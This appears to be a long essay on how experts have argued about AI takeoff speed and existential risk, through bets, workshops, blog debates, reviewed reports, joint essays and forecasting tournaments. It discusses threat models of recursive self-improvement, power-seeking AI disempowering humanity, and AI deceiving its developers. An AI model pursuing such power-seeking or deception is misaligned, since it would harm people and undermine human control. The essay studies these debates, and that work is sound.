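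Much of the argument was about the Wright brothers. Yudkowsky said that their airplane flew and earlier machines did not, and that nobody could have predicted this by studying trends in transportation. Cotra, restating Christiano's view, replied that the first flight didn't immediately change how people traveled, because that took a lot of investment and many better airplanes. She said that, in Christiano's view, AI had already had its first flight. This helped clarify the disagreement by turning an argument about the history of aviation into one about which event in AI corresponds to the first flight.

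Dialogue also exposed a possible misreading. Cotra had understood one of Yudkowsky's papers to say that some major innovation in the brain, beyond its size, separates humans from chimpanzees. In the chat he seemed more open to the idea that the difference was mostly size. She asked whether that should also make him more open to AI arriving through steady growth. He said no, because an invention can be made of familiar materials and still arrive without much warning.

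The participants had more trouble finding something to bet on. Cotra pointed out that Christiano had offered to bet on practically any quantity Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky answered that they each thought their own theory fit the present world, so they would look at the same data and give similar numbers for any question about the next few years. He imagined citing a trend as evidence for his view and Christiano then adopting it as his own forecast. Their theories disagreed most about the period just before the end of the world, when it would be too late to collect on a bet.

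Yudkowsky volunteered evidence against his own view, which people seldom do in a public quarrel. In October he posted a link that he described as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Soon afterward he posted a report that an AI had learned Atari games from very little practice, and suggested that, if true, it would falsify Christiano's view.

### A forecast about the Math Olympiad

They eventually found one numerical disagreement, about how soon an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where the world's best high-school students try to solve six problems over two days. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if it happened by 2024. Someone mentioned that the forecast on the site Metaculus was about 8% for an AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge, a formal version of the same goal, by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and asked Christiano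 for his estimate. Christiano said 4%.

Christiano then went through ten years of past problems, imagining what a very impressive theorem-proving program could do. He decided that a gold medal would have been unlikely in four of those years, difficult but possible in another four, and easier to imagine in the remaining two. He had underestimated how often a contestant could win gold after solving only four of the six problems. He wrote that he deserved to "lose some points regardless", and he raised his estimate to 8%. He kept his estimate at 4% for the separate claim that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the year.

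This is a rare example of someone reporting an update and giving the reason for it. Christiano also admitted that the reason might not fully explain the update, since people he knew kept giving higher estimates than his, which had probably influenced him.

In early 2022 Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability of an AI winning gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. No money was involved. Christiano proposed to keep score in bits, where one bit means that one person gave the actual outcome twice the probability the other did. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit (0.16/0.08 = 2). If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit (0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1).

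The post is unusual because Christiano also wrote down in advance what a gold medal would do to his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The formula for a consistent person's estimate gives the other half of this commitment. If a gold medal had an 8% chance and would raise his probability of a hard takeoff to 50%, then the absence of one should have lowered it to x, where

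0.30 = 0.08 × 0.50 + 0.92 × x,

so x is about 28%. A failure would have taught him very little, because he already expected it. A success would have mattered a lot, which makes the Olympiad something like a crux for Christiano. The post doesn't list any matching commitments by Yudkowsky, so it was not shown to be a double crux.

Christiano called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence or on whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete. He and Yudkowsky could have learned more about those subjects by betting on other questions, but they couldn't find one they disagreed on. Christiano had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky would have something to lose, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled before "the end of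 days".

Yudkowsky replied with three things he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on economic growth, but he said he didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on a model before people had faced the main danger from AI. After months of conversation, Yudkowsky had apparently still misjudged Christiano's view on two of the three. The bet on growth was also awkward, because it was hard to see how Yudkowsky could win it before the last moment.

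The Olympiad forecast came due in July 2025, when Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Wei as saying that the model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. Commenters on Christiano's post at first disagreed about whether this met the forecast's exact terms. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and one commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

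Yudkowsky had therefore won his one bit. An onlooker who had trusted the two men equally might now give Yudkowsky's view twice the weight of Christiano's, though Christiano thought a much smaller update would be reasonable, since neither of them had studied the question carefully. Both had considered a gold medal unlikely, and some people following the exchange had made better forecasts. One commenter put the chance at 30%. Another bet the market down from 58% to 40% soon after it opened, and thought the bet was a bargain.

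The result's implications for takeoff are less clear. Christiano had committed to treating it as evidence for Yudkowsky's side. But Wei said OpenAI had not used a narrow method built for the task, and a general language model that keeps improving until it wins gold also sounds much like the steady scaling Christiano had described in 2021. A commenter who looked back at the bet in 2025 had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". The forecast was precise enough to resolve cleanly, but it had always been only loosely connected to the original argument.

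In 2026 Christiano saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. That is consistent with the update he had promised, but the Olympiad was only one of many AI developments in those four years.

### A closed workshop in July 2025

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, ran into a similar problem when it brought the two sides together in a closed workshop. For a day and a half in July 2025, people from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits discussed how far AI could automate AI research. This is a central question in the wider debate because an AI that builds better AIs could leave people little time to notice that something is going wrong.

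In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that participants with strong opinions fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress toward AI far more capable than people in every domain. The other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still behind people in at least some important areas. The two groups easily talked past each other because they had different ideas of how research works.

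A standard formula, Amdahl's law, helps to show the difference. If AI does a fraction f of the research and does it s times as fast as people do, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast. Research then speeds up only about 9 times, because people still have to do the other 10% at their old pace. If AI's share rises to 99%, research speeds up about 50 times. People who expect an explosion think AI's share will keep rising toward 100%, with each improvement making the next one easier, while people who expect a bottleneck think it will stop rising, perhaps because AI can write code and run experiments but can't come up with a new research program.

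Toner and colleagues describe two other possibilities. Human researchers may keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do yet, in which case progress could be very fast but would still depend on people. Or AI could take over more and more of the research, but progress could still stall because each improvement takes more effort than the last.

All of these stories can begin with AI doing a growing share of the work, so new data may not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. To someone expecting slow progress, this suggested that the models lacked general intelligence. Someone expecting fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer and predict that the models would catch up once that software improved.

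The same thing happens with evidence on the other side. If AI automates more research tasks, one cluster expects those tasks to speed up the automation of the rest. The other can answer that AI has done the tasks that were easiest to describe and check, and that progress is about to stall. As an invented example, suppose the first cluster gave a 90% chance that AI would do half of all research tasks by some date, and the second gave 80%. If it happened, the evidence would favor the first by a factor of only 1.1. Yudkowsky predicted this problem when Cotra pressed him to bet, and it affected people who disagreed much more than he and Christiano did.

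The workshop still made the disagreement more precise by producing a list of questions whose answers should help show who is right. One is whether AI can learn a new task from a small amount of data. If it can, a system that has mastered AI research may quickly become good at running a company or designing medicines. If it needs large amounts of data for each new field, there will be a delay between automation inside AI companies and big effects outside them, which governments could use. Researchers can measure this before the larger question is settled.

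As another sign, Toner and colleagues suggest timing how quickly AI climbs a ladder of research tasks that goes from engineering, through running experiments and generating ideas, to setting a research strategy. But they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and AI may not show much progress there until shortly before it can do everything.

Privacy probably made some participants more candid. An employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. A successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Toner and colleagues say such conversations confirmed that companies' heavy use of AI in research wasn't just marketing. But outsiders can't question these anonymous speakers or check whether any of them changed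 their minds.

Participants gave very different probabilities for an explosion in AI capabilities, but they broadly agreed that one is possible and that governments and companies should start preparing for it. They also agreed that outsiders need better information about what happens inside AI companies. The two camps could support collecting the same data even though they expected to interpret it differently. After the workshop, people from both camps signed a joint essay.

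## Written exchanges and jointly signed essays

That essay's signers disagreed mainly about how suddenly AI will advance. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated this in late 2008, in dozens of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving itself until it is far more capable than anything else.

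### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Early on, Hanson listed seven points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. He thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

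Yudkowsky argued that once an AI was good enough at designing AI, it could improve itself, and each improvement would help it find the next. He saw no reason for this to stop at the human level, since evolution built the brain without foresight and neurons run at less than a millionth the speed of transistors.

Hanson answered with the story of Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse to the public in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better tools, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expected an AI to do. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so one project rarely gets far ahead.

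After nearly a month, Hanson described what he thought was the central disagreement. He distinguished an AI's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the many separate pieces it accumulates). If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and developers share much of it, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any project leaving the others behind. One project might still do so if a few architectural insights matter enormously. He calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰). He guessed that taking over the world would require about sixty doublings, or a factor of about a billion billion.

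Yudkowsky wrote that he had worn himself out on a walk asking how much of the problem of AI reduces to large insights, and why he believed his own answer. But his post was largely about the flaws of the human brain. Hanson said he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He objected that the brain's flaws don't show how easy it would be to find a long series of better designs.

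Hanson had also misread the claim he was attacking. He thought Yudkowsky expected all sixty doublings within about a week, but Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of development up to a critical point, and then growth by a factor of between a hundred and a million before the AI had nanotechnology. The next day Yudkowsky published a list of his positions without arguments, which would have been more useful a month earlier. He added that his case would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

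They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had tested on many cases of growth. Yudkowsky relied on ideas he had largely worked out for himself, and his main precedents were the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence. No discovery about AI was likely to settle this disagreement soon.

In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm. The audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterward. Hanson won, but the number of people taking either side fell from 85 to 65, and he told the audience they should be undecided. He gave himself little credit because he thought contrarians usually win such votes. A few days later he answered six of Yudkowsky's arguments one at a time in a blog post. For instance, Yudkowsky had pointed out how completely humans came to dominate chimpanzees,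 and Hanson replied that language and culture could explain this without any great improvement in the brain's design.

### What each man said later

Hanson's view hardly changed. In *AI Risk Again*, written in March 2023 while ChatGPT was alarming many people, he still expected the world economy to start doubling every few months or faster at some point in the next few centuries. The following month, in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) put the probability of a runaway AI at "much less than one percent". That scenario would require a technology that advances in large jumps, improves abilities broadly and stays secret within one project for a long time. He considered each of these rare and the combination rarer still.

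Yudkowsky did change his mind, but he moved further from Hanson. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) discusses a program by the AI company DeepMind that had taught itself the board game Go. Yudkowsky argued that if Hanson were right, such a capable system should have needed many components from many companies, yet this one was fairly simple and came from a single lab. Hanson replied that one capable system built mainly with one simple tool was little evidence either way.

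In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the old debate in one of the chats MIRI published. Yudkowsky said that the rise of deep learning had shifted his views a lot, but that he didn't remember Christiano's arguments shifting them at all. In 2008 he had focused on self-improvement because it was his strongest argument against Hanson's objections. AI then advanced quickly in what he called a more boring way, as companies ran simple methods on huge amounts of computing power. He thought this counted against Hanson, but he also saw his failure to consider it as a mistake.

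The crux Hanson wrote down in 2008 was therefore clear but incomplete. It was whether progress would come from architecture or content, but much of the progress came from computing power. In 2011 Hanson remarked that most AI successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation, but neither man made this central to the argument.

Yudkowsky mostly blamed the audience for his mistake. He said he had let all the readers nodding along to Hanson influence him, and had thought too much about how to persuade them. Thousands of people followed the debate, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* by Alexander, who was one of them. Writing gave the two men time to think, but they still faced the pressures of arguing in public.

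The posts have been more useful to other people than to Yudkowsky and Hanson themselves. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the side predictions each man made in them, which would be much harder to do with an unrecorded conversation. One commenter on the scoring post thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the questions, because both men expected the decisive developments to come later.

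### Paying for criticism

An author who invites reviews and agrees to publish them has less choice about which points to answer than Hanson and Yudkowsky had. In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, posted a *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and asked for feedback. He called its views rough and unstable. The report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

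| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Companies can build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans, at a price they can afford | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity for good | 40% |
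| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. This layout helps people find cruxes, because a critic can say which number is wrong and anyone can calculate how much it matters. Someone who raised only the third step, from 40% to 80%, would get 10%.

Open Philanthropy asked AI researchers, philosophers and others to review the report, and published 12 of the reviews along with the reviewers' probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, or one in five million. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gave 0.4%, the philosopher David Wallace 2% and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda 9%. Kokotajlo gave 65%, and Soares at least 77%. The reviewers still disagreed, but they were all answering the same questions, unlike people in most public arguments about p(doom).

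Soares's review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls the report clear and well reasoned but its 5% figure "much too low". Carlsmith's replies appear next to the comments, so readers can see which points he answered. Soares also objected to treating catastrophe as an outcome that requires every step in a chain to happen. If disaster requires six steps, each with an 80% chance, its probability is about 26%, but if survival requires six such steps, the probability of disaster is about 74%. Another reviewer similarly complained that the report focuses on how catastrophe might happen rather than on how humanity reaches a good outcome. A skeptic could reply that people would notice trouble and respond at several points, which is a reason to treat disaster as the outcome that requires every step. The six-step layout makes it easy to argue about the numbers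 and harder to notice the earlier choice of which outcome the steps lead to.

In a note added to his report in May 2022, Carlsmith publicly raised his estimate to more than 10%. He didn't explain the change there, so it isn't evidence that the reviews persuaded him. AI had also advanced a good deal in the meantime.

Two funders offered money for arguments that would change their minds. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced that it saw a 15% chance that, if human-level AI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of AI with catastrophic results. The fund promised $500,000 for work that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35%, and up to $1.5 million for a larger shift. FTX collapsed in November, before the deadline for entries, and the fund never announced a change to its estimate.

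Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023 and awarded six prizes totaling $225,000. One winning essay argued that AI is very unlikely to deceive its developers by default, and another that financial markets aren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy gave no new probabilities when it announced the winners. The judges said they valued some entries for their clear arguments even though they didn't accept the conclusions. The contest therefore rewarded good skeptical writing, but it isn't evidence that skeptics changed the funder's mind.

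The Future Fund's thresholds were still a good idea because they defined in advance what would count as a change of mind, which almost nobody does in an ordinary exchange of essays. One weakness was that the fund would both judge the entries and pay the prizes, though its plan to use superforecasters as additional judges would have helped.

### Two visions published in the same month

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and by coincidence Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks later. Neither was a reply to the other. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which companies automate AI research, superintelligence follows within a few years, and the worse of two endings is fatal for humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, and that deployment is slow enough to give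 institutions many chances to step in.

The AI Futures Project answered that summer with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which quotes long passages from the other essay and disputes six theses. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because practice on real roads is slow and mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributed the delay to how much data current AI needs, and argued that future AI could need much less.

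The reply identifies recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as the key disagreement, and criticizes the other side for treating it as "something of a sideshow".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, thanked Alexander, who had worked on the reply, but declined to answer it point by point. They thought he had mostly talked past them and that they would probably do the same to him. The points he saw as cruxes were "quite different" from the ones they did.

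Their example was a prediction that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. The reply had argued that evolution never selected people for forecasting contests, so human skill is unlikely to be the best possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think biology sets human ability, because they count the tools people use, including AI, as part of it. They wrote that after several readings they still couldn't tell where the two sides agreed. A live opponent could have quickly cleared this up by asking what they meant by human ability.

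Narayanan and Kapoor also denied that self-improvement was a crux for them. They think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI, so no improvement in its design could remove them. But in a footnote they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement may therefore be a crux for them under the looser definition. That depends on how much they think it would raise the chance that they are wrong, and they gave no number.

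The two sides disagreed even about present facts. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, as evidence that AI is spreading fast and mostly without hospitals' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently measured different things. Someone could ask the same doctors both questions, but each side only presented its own figure. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that as more evidence comes out, each side seems to grow more certain of its interpretation.

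They were at least consistent about which evidence matters to them. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 and interest in their essay surged, they cautioned that its new readers might have misunderstood it. The essay predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep growing quickly, so it isn't supported by a weak model or refuted by a strong one.

### Why a middle ground is hard to find

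Many readers looked for a position halfway between the two texts. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly hard because each text presents a coherent worldview, with its own vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence. Someone who takes a few claims from each may contradict themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

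The AI Futures Project kept asking Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, and they said it would look much like 2025. The project then asked about 2035 or 2045 and saw the lack of a concrete scenario as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that writing such scenarios makes sense only within the project's worldview, because in their own the outcome depends heavily on what people and institutions choose to do.

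This is a reasonable objection to detailed stories about 2045, but it also makes their own view harder to test. The AI Futures Project had published the years by which its members thought strong AI was as likely as not to arrive, so anyone can check whether it has by then. It could not get a comparable date from Narayanan and Kapoor and had to guess one from their comparison with the 50 to 100 years between industrialization and electrification.

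The argument that the worldviews can't be mixed also seems too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can accept one set without the other. A person could, without contradiction, expect businesses to adopt AI slowly and worry that a lab will lose control of a very capable system.

They preferred moderated conversations to written rebuttals and had taken part in eight to ten of them over the past year. They wrote that people understand each other faster when they can respond at once, and that it is easier to ask a stupid question in a private conversation that will be edited before publication. One of them had also heard Kokotajlo concede on a podcast that his 2021 predictions about AI's effects on society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction, although his technical predictions had been remarkably accurate.

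### The joint essay of November 2025

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by six authors, grew out of such conversations. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had worked on *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor represented the "normal technology" side. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft from what they had told him at The Curve, the CSET workshop and elsewhere. They then rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

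Much of the essay concerns "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The essay uses the term for AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and at lower cost. The table summarizes the eleven points of agreement and the disagreements the essay records beside them.

| | Both sides agree that | They still disagree about |
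|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier |
| 2 | Strong AGI built and deployed within ten years would not be normal | Whether to expect this |
| 3 | AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of ability) | How much the scores reveal about real work |
| 4 | In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | How long such failures will last |
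| 5 | AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Whether something far bigger will quickly follow |
| 6 | Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls could contain superhuman AI |
| 7 | AI must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons | Whether this might change once developers can show that an AI is safe |
| 8 | AI companies should accept transparency rules, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Nothing stated |
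| 9 | Governments need the expertise to follow what the AI industry is doing | Nothing stated |
| 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
| 11 | Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion in capabilities |

The essay's great advantage over the earlier exchange is that either side could strike out a misstatement of its views before publication. Hanson had to correct himself in public, and Narayanan and Kapoor had to write a new essay to say that their critics had misread them. The joint essay presents each side's position in words that side accepted, next to the position it rejects. This doesn't quite show that either side could state the other's case unaided, since much of the wording was Carlini's.

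Some of the agreement depends on loose wording. All the authors say that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* authors agree "only barely", and Kokotajlo's median estimate is 2030. He could mean a little over 50% by "probably", while Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't expect strong AGI anytime soon, could mean 99%. Similarly, the essay's most concrete claim about benchmarks is that AI systems could possibly master a long list of them by 2027 or 2028, and someone could accept that while giving it a 10% chance. Readers could see how much the authors agreed if each author had given a probability for every point.

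### Lab or world

The most useful disagreement appears beside the second point. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within ten years, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they don't think anyone can produce strong AGI in a lab, for example by making language models larger. They think an AI will need a long period of real-world feedback, which will limit the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* predicts that companies will more likely than not automate AI research and reach superintelligence within about a decade, and that progress will then accelerate dramatically.

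Whether strong AGI can be developed in a lab or has to learn slowly in the world is clearly a crux for Narayanan and Kapoor. It is probably one for the *AI 2027* team too, since an AI that had to learn each job by doing it for years could hardly transform the world as fast as they expect. But the essay doesn't say what they would conclude if AI did have to learn that way, so it doesn't establish a double crux.

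It also names no observation that would settle the matter before strong AGI arrives. In the comments, one reader asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. As a test for Narayanan and Kapoor, the reader asked whether they thought it extremely unlikely that an AI could learn to handle complex travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. The CSET workshop had already listed much the same question, about how much data AI needs to learn a new task. The authors wrote that they were still working together on ways to tell early which future is coming, and the CRUX project later took up that task.

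### Agreement found and views changed

Much of the common ground that the essay made visible existed before Carlini drafted it. Some of the authors had spent the two days of the CSET workshop looking for near-term disagreements that they felt strongly about, and were surprised to find none. The AI Futures Project had already written in its critical reply that many of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy recommendations matched its own, including transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. It called the pair "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

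The essay does report some updates toward the skeptical side. Since *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median year for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. But the essay attributes these changes to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, not to anything Narayanan or Kapoor had said.

Narayanan and Kapoor report no change in their own views in the essay, but they had reported one in their guide two months earlier. They used to think AI seems to spread unusually fast only because people always see the change they are living through as the biggest. They now believe the feeling has a real basis, because new AI features reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them, whereas the internet arrived gradually in most homes. This is a clear update with a stated reason, although they don't credit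 the other side with it and still think actual adoption is slow.

None of these people publicly named an opponent's argument as the reason for changing an important estimate, and neither did Hanson or Yudkowsky. Some of them may have been persuaded more than they said, since a writer can come to accept a good objection over several months and forget where it came from.

### What writing adds and loses

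Writing helps make positions precise and keeps them available. Carlsmith's six numbers and Yudkowsky's bare list of positions let a critic respond to what the author believes. But the two surveys of doctors show that people can use the extra time writing allows to find evidence for their own side, as Mercier and Sperber would expect.

Written exchanges are bad at dealing with misunderstandings. Hanson spent weeks on a version of foom that Yudkowsky considered wrong by many orders of magnitude, and Alexander wrote thousands of words about cruxes that his opponents didn't recognize as theirs. Co-authors can't ignore each other's objections as easily as opponents can, but they can leave out whatever they don't agree on, and outsiders don't know what was in the earlier drafts.

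The joint essay worked partly because its authors had already talked so much and a third person took on the first draft. It also depended on people who wanted to cooperate, and the two sides had praised each other in print before they began. The six authors do not include Alexander, whose reply had led Narayanan and Kapoor to give up on rebuttals, or anyone with views as firm as Yudkowsky's or LeCun's. Readers would learn more about the method's limits from an essay by Yudkowsky and LeCun, but someone would first have to persuade the two to write it.

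## Forecasting exercises with both camps

The joint essay could report agreement that something would "probably" happen without revealing how likely each contributor thought it was. A forecasting exercise requires participants to give probabilities at the start and again at the end, so the organizers can see who changed their mind and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, has run two such exercises with people from both camps. In both, most of the disagreement remained after months of discussion.

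### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. According to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages and were rewarded both for forecasting accurately and for writing persuasive reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These incentives are better than ChangeMyView's deltas, which reward persuasion alone.

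Forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored in time to pay the most accurate forecasters. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, noting that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The organizers therefore also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, since they could check those predictions at once.

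The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were more pessimistic about the other extinction risks too, but the gap was much wider for AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months. They say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and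 overestimated how worried other participants were.

The first of these observations also has an innocent explanation. Two theories can agree about the next few years and still differ enormously about what follows, as Yudkowsky and Christiano had found. The second is harder to explain away, and Peter McCluskey, a participant, came close to confirming it. He wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten some smart people considered recent AI advances hype, and he arrived unprepared to argue with them.

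Participants also complained about how the tournament ran, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) collects several of their complaints. Damien Laird saw comments and chat messages dwindle over the months. McCluskey noticed no participants with substantial machine learning expertise. Alexander, an outside reader, suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. If the critics were right, the lack of persuasion in the tournament is evidence only about distracted participants.

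### Eleven people from each camp

To find out, FRI ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration between 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. It published the full report in 2024.

All the skeptics had taken part in the tournament, where they had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% and impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended the first of these participants.

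The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes a future in which AI permanently took control but left billions of people alive and prosperous.

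The participants worked for eight weeks and were paid for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Skeptics read a set of essays arguing for concern and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. A moderator attended most of these calls, and the organizers stepped in the few times an exchange became combative.

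This design removed most of the obstacles to changing one's mind in public. There was no audience, the published report used aliases, and the stated goal was to understand the disagreement. The design resembled the Delphi method, but with a lot of debate.

### How far they moved

The medians moved slightly closer together. How much closer depends on the scale.

| | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the odds |
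|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 | 333 |
| End | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 208 |

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. The concerned group's probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and the skeptics' 0.10% means 1 to 999, so the concerned group's odds were 333 times the skeptics'. The concerned group moved 5 percentage points and the skeptics only 0.02, but their odds changed by similar proportions, falling by a quarter for the concerned group and rising by a fifth for the skeptics.

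Percentage points are the better scale for deciding how much to spend on prevention, since expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. Odds are better for measuring how far apart the two camps are in persuasion terms, because evidence multiplies odds. To get from 0.12% to 20%, the median skeptic would need evidence 208 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. That is equivalent to nearly eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely in the first world.

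The medians also leave out much of what changed. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one did not change theirs and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked people why they had changed their estimates. Three of the six concerned participants said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them dropped from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Another had learned that the record of humans driving related species extinct was less bleak than they had thought. A third went from 65% to 55% after arguments on the forum led them to give more weight to futures in which AI takes over but doesn't kill everyone.

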